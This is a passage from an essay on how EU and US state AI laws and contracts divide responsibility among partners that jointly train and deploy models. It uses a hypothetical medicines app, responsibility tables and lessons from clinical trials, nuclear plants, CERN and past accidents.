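The rules on general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025. Just before that, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained whom the rules cover. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above this threshold that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing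 speech, doesn't count. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Situation | Who did the training | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A company commissions a model from another firm and markets it | The other firm | The company that commissioned it |
| A developer uploads its model to a repository that someone else runs | The developer | The developer |
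| A consortium has a model developed for it and releases it | Various members or outsiders | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A developer supplies a model outside the EU, and a customer builds it into a product for the EU market | The developer | The developer, unless it clearly excluded use in the EU; then the customer |

In the commissioned case, provider duties fall on a company that may never have examined the weights, rather than on the firm that chose the data and ran the tests. Excluding EU use can have a similar effect, because a customer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider of a model it didn't train, and its supplier has no reason to help. The repository rule better matches responsibility to what each party knows, since a site like Hugging Face can't know how each uploader trained its model.

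The consortium rule gives regulators one institution to contact. For OpenEuroLLM, that is Charles University, the coordinator. For BigScience, a regulator would probably look to Hugging Face, which made the decisions when deadlines came. The rule is harder to apply to Apertus, because two universities and a computing centre led the project together. The guidelines have no example of two companies developing a model jointly, as Apple and Google say they do. They leave such cases to individual assessment.

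Universities can count as providers, because the definition includes public bodies and covers models that they give away. But a model counts as being on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". A consortium that publishes weights purely for research could argue that its release was not commercial. That argument would be weaker if a member company sold services based on the model.

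Even a clearly identified provider may have little safety work to do. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the weights under a free and open licence and meets some other conditions. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Charles University could therefore be the provider of a smaller model that never refuses a request, and these rules would not require it to find out what the model might help people do.

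### When a modification creates a new provider

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the European Commission expects such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the training company in the medicines project starts from another developer's model with 8 billion weights, trained on 12 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the original took 6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 1.9 × 10²³. The company fine-tunes the model on 30 billion tokens about medicines, which takes 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.25% of the original amount, so it doesn't become a provider. Because the number of weights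 stays the same, it would have to train on more than 4 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

If the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines set the limit instead at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. In this example, the limit would fall to about 0.7 trillion tokens.

| Further training | Share of original computing | Provider if the original amount is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
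|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | 0.25% | No | No |
| 3 trillion tokens | 25% | No | Yes |
| 5 trillion tokens | 42% | Yes | Yes |

A customer can therefore become a provider because its supplier keeps its figures secret. The new provider's duties usually cover only the modification, such as documenting it and summarising the added data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models and has to notify the Commission.

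Computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The law firm DLA Piper has seen institutions quickly and materially change an open model's capabilities with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original computing. The Apertus team's altered test copies stopped refusing requests with far less extra training than that. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat an important change that used less computing as creating a new provider. That helps regulators, but a small firm can't be sure in advance whether its changes will make it a new provider. Several firms could also modify a model in turn, each using 25% of the original computing, without any of them passing the threshold.

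The threshold applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model however much computing it takes. A consortium member that fine-tunes a model for the coordinator would therefore not become a provider, but it might if it made the same change for its own product. In unclear cases, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights. This could matter when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never receives a copy.

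The Commission's AI Office has had full powers to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, order recalls, require measures against risks and impose fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The July amendment extended the AI Office's powers to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, with exceptions that include regulated products. If one firm trains a model and runs a chatbot on it, the office generally supervises both. If two unrelated firms divide the work, the office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the chatbot. It could then be unclear which regulator, and which company, is responsible for a fault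 in how the model and chatbot work together.

### Whom the US state laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

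| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The same |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates | The same |
| Connection with the state | No equivalent clause | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts accredited New York institutions for academic research, and the Empire AI consortium |

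All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it can't wait until it is certain. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments.

An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue is therefore "large" if a company with $2 billion in revenue owns it. An investor that supplies most of the money and computing power but doesn't control the developer is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count.

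A consortium of universities would probably fall outside both laws because its model would be too small. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of their threshold. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

If a consortium trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, New York's exemption would cover only its New York universities, and only for academic research. A company in the consortium, or a university in Zurich, could still be a frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that California has no such exemption. The consortium's duties would also depend on its legal form. A new nonprofit with little revenue and no controlling member would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would avoid the heavier duties. If one university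 did the training, its own revenue would count, and a university with hospitals can easily exceed the $500 million threshold.

Partners might also divide the training so that neither reaches the threshold alone. Suppose two companies each contribute 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations to one model. New York's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert, so the state could treat the two as a single developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. California's act has no such definition, so the partners could more easily argue that neither is covered.

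When one partner trains a frontier model and another deploys it, these laws hold the partner that trained it responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final New York act also excludes "distilled" models, which are smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a larger one.

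This division could leave a gap in cases like Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. Neither state counts giving a model to someone else mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. If the recipient then tests the model on the public, the developer may not yet have had to publish anything about it, and the recipient isn't a frontier developer. The developer would still have to report a critical safety incident.

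Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These audits will be compulsory, unlike METR's work inside Anthropic, which the company agreed to. But the duty falls on the developer, so an auditor may see little of what a deployment partner does with the model.

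### One answerable party or several

The patient who bled after taking ibuprofen doesn't know which company compressed the model or which one capped its answers. If the law holds the deploying company responsible for the whole app, she and the regulator need to pursue only that company, and it can't defend itself by blaming its partners. A test is also less likely to be skipped because everyone expects someone else to run it. And the company has a reason to demand information from its suppliers, because it will be liable for harm caused by anything they fail to tell it.

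The main objection to holding one party fully responsible is that no party may know enough to bear that responsibility, because knowledge is spread along the supply chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, yet they work closest to where harm occurs. Any party held fully responsible would therefore be liable for things it could neither know about nor control.

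Microsoft helped fund that research. The researchers propose keeping the user of an AI system primarily responsible, which a large supplier has reason to like. But they take responsibility for their views, and they also propose duties for suppliers.

Defenders of the single-party approach can reply that the company held responsible should demand the knowledge it lacks and refuse to buy without it. Apple can probably do this with Google, but a small pharmacy firm has to accept the terms it is offered. A statute can partly offset this weak bargaining position by requiring suppliers to cooperate, as the amended Article 25 does, provided suppliers can't opt out through their own terms.

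When the law holds one party responsible, the others may also do less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer did less when a weak rule bound only the downstream firm. This is a reason to share duties, but sharing them makes it easier for each party to blame another. The RAISE Act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or company was responsible for a harm.

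For a product like the medicines app, the better solution is probably to make the deploying company answer to patients and regulators for the whole app, and to give each supplier a duty, enforceable by a regulator, to provide that company with specific information and access. The amended rules for high-risk systems come close to this. This arrangement works less well for a model that anyone can download, because its developers don't know whom they would have to inform.

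### What partners can change by contract

Partners can agree on who runs each test, keeps the records, contacts the regulator and ultimately pays, but they can't transfer a statutory role just by naming someone else. If the deploying company sells the app under its own name, a contract clause naming the university as "the provider" won't stop a regulator from pursuing the company.

The institutions can change the facts on which the role depends, for instance by having the training company market the app instead. The AI Act also makes an exception for contracts in one case. When a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, Article 25 lets the two parties allocate the provider's obligations differently.

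Being the provider doesn't settle who compensates an injured person. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the Act gives injured people no right to sue. They have to rely on other law, such as negligence and product liability.

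The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. Member states are due to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract between the companies can limit that right. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If universities give away a model on those terms and a company builds it into a paid app, the company alone will generally be liable for harm caused by a defect in the model.

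Suppose a court awards the patient €400,000 and finds both the deploying company and the training company liable. Their contract requires the training company to reimburse the deploying company up to €100,000. The patient can collect the full amount from the deploying company, which gets €100,000 back and bears the other €300,000. If the deploying company is bankrupt, she can claim the full €400,000 from the training company, and the cap doesn't limit her claim. If the training company is bankrupt instead, the deploying company may have to bear the whole sum, so before relying on a partner's promise to pay, it should check that the partner has the money or insurance to do so.

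## Arrangements that keep responsibility clear

A promise to pay helps only after a patient has been harmed. Partners can also use their agreement to make harm less likely, by deciding who must act and giving that person the means to do it. Drug trials, nuclear power and particle physics have different arrangements for who stays responsible when several organisations share dangerous work.

### Three older models

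A company testing a new drug usually relies on hospitals to treat the participants and on outside firms to analyse samples or run the databases. UCSF's *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes* (2026) explains that the international rules now call all such firms "service providers". Those rules are in ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), which drug regulators and industry bodies wrote together. The sponsor, which takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing a trial, may transfer tasks to others but keeps overall responsibility for them, so it can't excuse a bad result by blaming the laboratory it hired. It must define everyone's role in a documented agreement and keep overseeing the work.

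Under the guideline, an ethics committee must approve a trial before the first participant enrols. Only members independent of the sponsor and the investigator (the doctor in charge at a site) may vote, which keeps the decision from people who want the trial to go ahead. Changes to the trial plan also need prior approval, unless they are purely administrative or remove an immediate hazard. The medicines partners should copy the hazard exception so that the deploying company can lift its length cap at once and get approval afterwards.

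When a clinical trial has several sponsors, the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (2014) lets them divide their duties by written contract and makes all of them responsible for any duty the contract doesn't assign. Under a similar rule, all four partners would have been responsible for the missing test in the medicines table, so each would have had a reason to fill in the blank row.

Unlike an AI model on general release, a trial has a fixed plan, a list of consenting participants, and an end date. The developer of a released model may not know who uses it. The trial arrangement therefore suits a limited pilot of the medicines app much better than a set of published weights.

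The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) places prime responsibility for a nuclear installation's safety on the licence holder. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) adds that the licence holder can't delegate this responsibility, although designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties of their own. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators are liable even for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should similarly stay responsible for misuse of their models.

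The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows the limits of this rule. Everyone knew which company held the plant's licence, so the responsible company was easy to identify after the accident. But this didn't make anyone look hard for the hazard beforehand. According to research that Kierans and colleagues cite, Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying with the rules.

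A nuclear operator needs a licence before it loads fuel, the regulator can revoke that licence, and the reactor stays in one place. Most AI developers need no licence to train a model, and once they publish the weights, thousands of people can run copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers is much more like a reactor operator.

Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, are most like an AI consortium because universities from many countries jointly build one machine and no single employer is in charge of them all. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Collaboration in the NA61/SHINE experiment* (2008) covers 24 institutions and names one person, Zoltan Fodor, as safety officer. According to an annex, he took over 25 radioactive sources, and formal responsibility for them, from the safety officer of an earlier experiment on 18 September 2007.

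Under CERN's general conditions for experiments (2008), the collaboration proposes a safety officer and the head of a CERN department appoints them, so the officer's authority comes from the laboratory. Equipment must meet the safety rules before CERN agrees in writing to its installation, and CERN's safety staff may inspect it later. In the largest experiments, a technical coordinator employed by CERN has safety duties similar to a department head's (Goehring-Crinon, 2017, *The CERN Safety Policy and Organization in matters of Safety*). Safety specialists advise, but the person who runs the work is accountable for it. At CMS, one of these experiments, a safety office keeps the technical coordinator informed and coordinates the other safety officers (CERN, *Who are we?*).

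CERN can do all this because it owns the site and supplies the particle beams. Members of an AI consortium often train and deploy models on their own machines, where a safety officer from another institution can't block access. CERN's hazards, such as radiation and heavy lifting, also mainly threaten people on the site, while a released model can harm people with no connection to the project. These documents set out duties but don't show that those duties reduced accidents.

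### A named officer and a written agreement

An accountable officer is a person who answers for a task on an institution's behalf. When everyone knows who this is, partners don't wait for each other to act, and a worried tester knows whom to call. British banking has used this approach on a large scale since 2016, requiring senior managers to sign statements of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, most of the firms surveyed thought the rules had improved behaviour. But the firms were judging themselves, for their own regulator, and there was no comparison group.

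The arrangement fails when the post is empty or its holder doesn't know what it involves. To prevent both, CERN (2017) requires each institution that sends people to an experiment to appoint a safety correspondent, who passes on information about hazards. The correspondent signs a form accepting the duties, the appointment lasts at most five years unless the institution renews it, and the institution's team leader must make sure that someone always holds the post.

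An officer may also have conflicting duties. At NA61/SHINE, Fodor coordinated both the detector's safety and the board in charge of the detector. This probably gave him detailed knowledge of the equipment, but it also meant that he was checking work he helped to run. If a small collaboration has nobody else who is qualified, an outsider should review the officer's decisions from time to time.

The consortium agreement sets out the rest of the division of responsibility. The best support for this is still Cummings and Kiesler's finding that collaborations which divided responsibility for tasks had better outcomes, though the study measured research output, not safety. A useful agreement also specifies who must tell whom about hazards. CERN's *RACI Matrix* for its contracts requires CERN's own technical officer to inform the contractor of the risks of the job. Similarly, the training company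 in the medicines project would have to tell the university about each compression before the university tests anything.

Ryan and colleagues list the ways such a division can fail. For example, a duty may exist on paper, but nobody has told the person who holds it. Agreements also go out of date, so NA61/SHINE made most of its agreement non-binding to let its board reassign tasks as the work changed. It kept CERN's general conditions and the transfer of equipment legally binding. AI partners could do the same, with a binding rule on who may release a model and a flexible list of who runs which test.

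### Control over deployment and a record of decisions

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India showed that a written rule achieves little when a partner already has a working copy. A technical control can make the rule harder to ignore. In the medicines project, the training company could keep the model on its own server and compute a fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the university approved a version, it would sign that fingerprint with a cryptographic key, and the server would run only versions with a valid signature. The compressed model would have had a new fingerprint and no signature, so the server wouldn't have run it.

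The check could still have missed the length cap, because the cap was a setting in the app and not part of the model. The fingerprint has to cover every setting that affects what the patient sees. Whoever administers the server can also switch the check off, so a second partner should receive an alert when that happens. The control no longer works once somebody has copied the weights elsewhere.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because no one checked a software installation. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending millions of unintended orders. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to review the installation. An automatic comparison of the servers' software versions would have caught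 the mistake, though a single case can't show how often such checks prevent losses.

A decision log records who approved what, on what evidence, and who disagreed. For the medicines app, an entry should give the version's fingerprint, the test results, any objections and what would make the partners reconsider. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, must keep similar records of their key decisions on risk. They must also report to the EU's AI Office how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

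People may write such entries for a future judge instead of for their colleagues. As Kierans and colleagues argue, good documentation reduces careful developers' exposure to liability. But a record of ignored warnings increases that exposure, so lawyers may advise staff to write less. Partners can reduce the temptation by letting objectors enter their own reasons, on the same day, in a log that nobody can edit later.

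### A shared safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The offshore oil, rail and nuclear industries use them. Ryan and colleagues write that a safety case can set out people's roles in advance and later serve as evidence in court of who took reasonable care. In a shared project, it can also connect the partners' separate tests, because each claim in the argument relies on the one before.

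| Claim | Who must support it | Evidence | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data cover the dangerous drug combinations | University | Comparison with a pharmacists' list | A newly discovered interaction |
| The trained model gives the right warnings | University | Answers to 300 test questions | Any change to the weights |
| The compressed model still gives them | Training company | The same questions, put to the compressed version | Further compression |
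| The app shows the whole warning | Deploying company | The finished answers as they appear on a phone | A new length limit or screen layout |

The last column does the most to prevent the original accident because it shows each partner which of its own changes would invalidate someone else's evidence. The Code of Practice similarly requires a company to justify why its model's risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

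Combining the claims also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Every partner could be confident in its own part even though the app had nearly a one-in-five chance of a serious gap. The table is also missing a claim about whether patients understand the warning.

A safety case is reliable only if people check it properly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, which three organisations had shared, had missed the danger. BAE Systems wrote it and left more than 40% of the hazards open while giving the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without properly reading the reports, and the Ministry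 of Defence's project team accepted it. All three tended to assume that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

### Routes for bad news

With an escalation route, people know where to take a problem if the first person they tell does nothing. This matters most between institutions, which have no manager in common. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching because of the cold. NASA officials disputed the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. All seven crew members died in the accident that followed. The presidential commission that investigated found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

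The engineers had objected, and both organisations had procedures, but their objection had to pass through managers on each side who wanted the disagreement settled. Partners in an AI project can avoid this by letting testers send an unresolved objection directly to whoever signs the release, with a copy to every other partner.

Whistleblowing, which means reporting to an authority or the public against an employer's wishes, is for when escalation fails. The Code of Practice lists freedom from retaliation, anonymous surveys and an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy only as examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, so a company could sign the Code and choose others. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers, so a university researcher who tests a company's model may need to rely on other law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) also covers people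 who work for contractors and suppliers. No law can easily protect a university from a company that stops inviting it to test.

### Independent assurance

In outside assurance, someone without a stake in the release checks whether the other arrangements work. METR's staff inside Anthropic do some of this checking. Developers usually choose their evaluators and often pay them. A large experiment in India tested how much that matters.

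*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat and 473 industrial plants. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

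This is some of the best evidence for any arrangement in this area, because the plants didn't choose which group they joined. But the auditors were measuring known pollutants with a legal limit, and an auditor of an AI model may not know what to measure. A consortium could still copy the method by paying its evaluators from a common fund and having a second team repeat a random sample of their tests.

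### Roles in the EU Code and the NIST framework

The Code of Practice divides responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four parts. It allows for different company structures, but presumes that a large company complies if it assigns the four parts as follows.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
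| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the measures are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

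Ownership goes to the only people who can change the research, even though they also profit most from a release. The separate risk executive balances them. The Code also requires the company to give everyone in the table suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which a RACI table does not cover. Smaller firms may use simpler versions.

Signing the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The greater difficulty for distributed development is that the Code allocates all four responsibilities within one company and treats other institutions mainly as sources of outside assurance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on the Code, is also written for a single hypothetical developer. If a university coordinates a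 consortium, its governing board has no power over researchers at the other members. The members would have to establish shared authority by agreement, perhaps with a joint oversight committee and a risk officer whom no member's research director can dismiss.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary and written for a single organisation. It has four functions: govern (set policies and roles), map (identify risks), measure (test and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them). It recommends that an organisation document roles and lines of communication, make its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and have policies on risks from third parties. It doesn't specify which of several partners should perform each function.

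One proposal would fill this gap with "joint accountability agreements". In its example, a developer, a testing firm and a cybersecurity firm divide the framework's functions among themselves. The developer handles most of govern, map and measure, the testing firm works on measure and manage, and the cybersecurity firm handles parts of govern and manage. The agreement also covers liability, audits, penalties for breaking it and what happens when it ends.

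These last provisions are useful, but each function is too broad to assign as a whole. Both the developer and the tester would measure, so each might leave a difficult test to the other. The tester and the security firm would manage the risks, although only the developer could retrain the model. Partners need to assign individual tasks, such as running a test or setting its pass mark. The proposal's supporters also accept that it depends on trust and on partners being willing to hold each other to account.

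### Objections to clear assignment

Any sign-off can become a formality. The Nimrod case shows this, and surgical checklists, which teams use to confirm steps aloud before and after operating, may be another example. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted checklists, a difference that could be due to chance. Both studies compared periods before and after, so other changes could have affected the results. But the Ontario hospitals reported very high use of the checklist, and one plausible explanation is that some staff were completing the form without doing the checks.

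Partners can make it harder for reviewers to sign off on a version without examining it. They can ask each reviewer to name the result that worried them most, or occasionally plant a known fault in a test version and see whether anyone refuses to approve it. If a reviewer has approved 50 versions and refused none, the engineers may be excellent, but the partners should check whether the reviews are thorough.

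A named person can also become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A control panel light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators. Ryan and colleagues call a similar problem a "liability sink", and the safety driver in the Uber case may be an example.

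The usual reply is that authority and accountability should go together. An officer who can delay a release, see all the results and spend money on another test has much less reason to object to answering for a failure. Officers should also be free to refuse the post, or resign from it publicly, if they don't get those powers. Managers at British banks have a further protection, because regulators must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Ryan and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without fear of blame. These measures reduce the unfairness but don't remove it, because a company in trouble can still dismiss its safety officer and declare the matter closed.

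Clear boundaries may discourage people from raising problems outside them. This is a serious worry because many of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed already thought that harm was someone else's job. They could cite a detailed table of responsibilities as a reason not to raise a problem.

In Goehring-Crinon's account, people at every level of CERN must ensure that their own activities are safe and interact safely with other people's. When two departments share a building, their heads must agree on a common safety officer, according to CERN's *TSO Info Hub*. The medicines partners could similarly require everyone to report any hazard they notice and make one partner responsible for acting on it.

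Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the US have been able to report hazards to a confidential system run by NASA, which can't punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. A similar system for a small AI project would get far fewer reports, but the project's members would still need time to write them.

### The completed table

The medicines partners can now fill in their table. The letters again stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The extra column lists what the accountable partner needs to do its job.

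| Task | University | Training company | Computing centre | Deploying company | What the A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | R | A | I | C | The right to reject data |
| Test the trained model and each compressed version | R | A | I | C | Every version, and money for tests |
| Test the finished app | R | C | I | A | The real settings, and notice of model changes |
| Approve or refuse release | C* | C | I | A, R | All results, including bad ones |
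| Receive and investigate incident reports | C | R | R | A, R | Access to every partner's records |
| Take the app offline | I | I | I | A, R | A switch, and someone on duty at all hours |
| Repair the model | C | A, R | C | C | The weights and computing time |
| Decide whether a later change needs new tests | A, R | C | I | C | Advance notice of every change |

\* No release without the signature of the university's pharmacist.

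The deploying company is responsible for the finished app because it sells the app and can delay its release. The training company is responsible for tests of its own model, despite its interest in good results, because only it can supply every version. To offset that interest, the university runs the tests, signs the release and decides which changes require retesting. If the training company made that last decision, it could avoid retesting compressed versions of the model by classifying each compression as routine.

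Each A should correspond to a named person and a deputy. The table also shows that the university does most of the checking, which is a weakness because the project depends heavily on a few researchers.

### A failed test just before launch

Suppose the app is due to launch on a Monday. On the Friday before, the university tests the final version with its 300 questions about dangerous combinations, and four answers lack the warning. The partners had agreed that every answer must include it. This standard is less strict than it sounds, because an app that missed 1% of warnings would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering all 300 questions correctly.

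The researcher sends the result to both the deploying company's accountable officer and the training company, so that no one person can withhold it. The deploying company's sales director proposes launching anyway and fixing the fault within a week. If patients ask 5,000 such questions in that week, and the test is representative, about 67 answers will lack a warning. The pharmacist refuses to sign, so the server rejects the app, and the officer postpones the launch.

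The company may believe that the test is wrong, so the agreement should name an outside pharmacist who can settle disputes within, say, three working days, with the launch on hold until then. In this case there is no dispute, because on Saturday the engineers discover that the length cap cut off the four warnings.

They remove the cap, which changes the app's fingerprint and cancels any earlier approval. The engineers want to repeat only the four failed questions. The university decides that all 300 need repeating, because longer answers might bury warnings that patients used to see. On Tuesday every answer passes, the pharmacist signs, and the app launches on Wednesday, two days late. The log records the fault, its cause and the proposal to launch regardless.

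If the pharmacist had been ill, the deputy could have signed. If both had been away, the launch would have waited. The partners should accept the possibility of such a delay in advance, because they are unlikely to accept it calmly on launch day.

### A partner that leaves

Ten months later the university withdraws because its grant has ended. The project loses its testers, its reviewer of later changes and the only person who can sign a release. If the agreement doesn't cover withdrawal, the companies can't lawfully release even a repair. Both want to keep selling the app, so they will probably agree to delete the clause that requires the signature. The project will then have lost its main safeguard without anyone deciding that it was unnecessary.

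The handover of radioactive sources at NA61/SHINE is a good pattern to follow. It recorded what changed hands, when, and who became responsible. The university would list the test questions, past results and any unresolved worries. A named pharmacist at another institution would sign for them and receive a new key, and the training company would cancel the old one. The university would still have to answer questions about the tests it had run, because only its researchers know why they chose those 300.

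Until a successor signs, the app can stay on the last approved version, and nobody may release a new one except to remove an immediate hazard. This can't go on indefinitely, because doctors may discover a dangerous combination that the old model doesn't account for. The partners could set a limit of 90 days, after which the deploying company takes the app offline.

The training company, which holds the weights, would be harder to replace. CERN's general conditions require an institution that supplies equipment to leave it available until the experiment is complete, and to give the other members an irrevocable licence to use any proprietary information it contributed. The medicines partners could have the computing centre keep an encrypted copy of the weights, which the others may use if the training company leaves or goes bankrupt. But they would still need engineers who know how to retrain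 the model. If they can't hire any, they can keep running and testing the model, but the deploying company has to switch the app off if a test finds a serious fault they can't work around.
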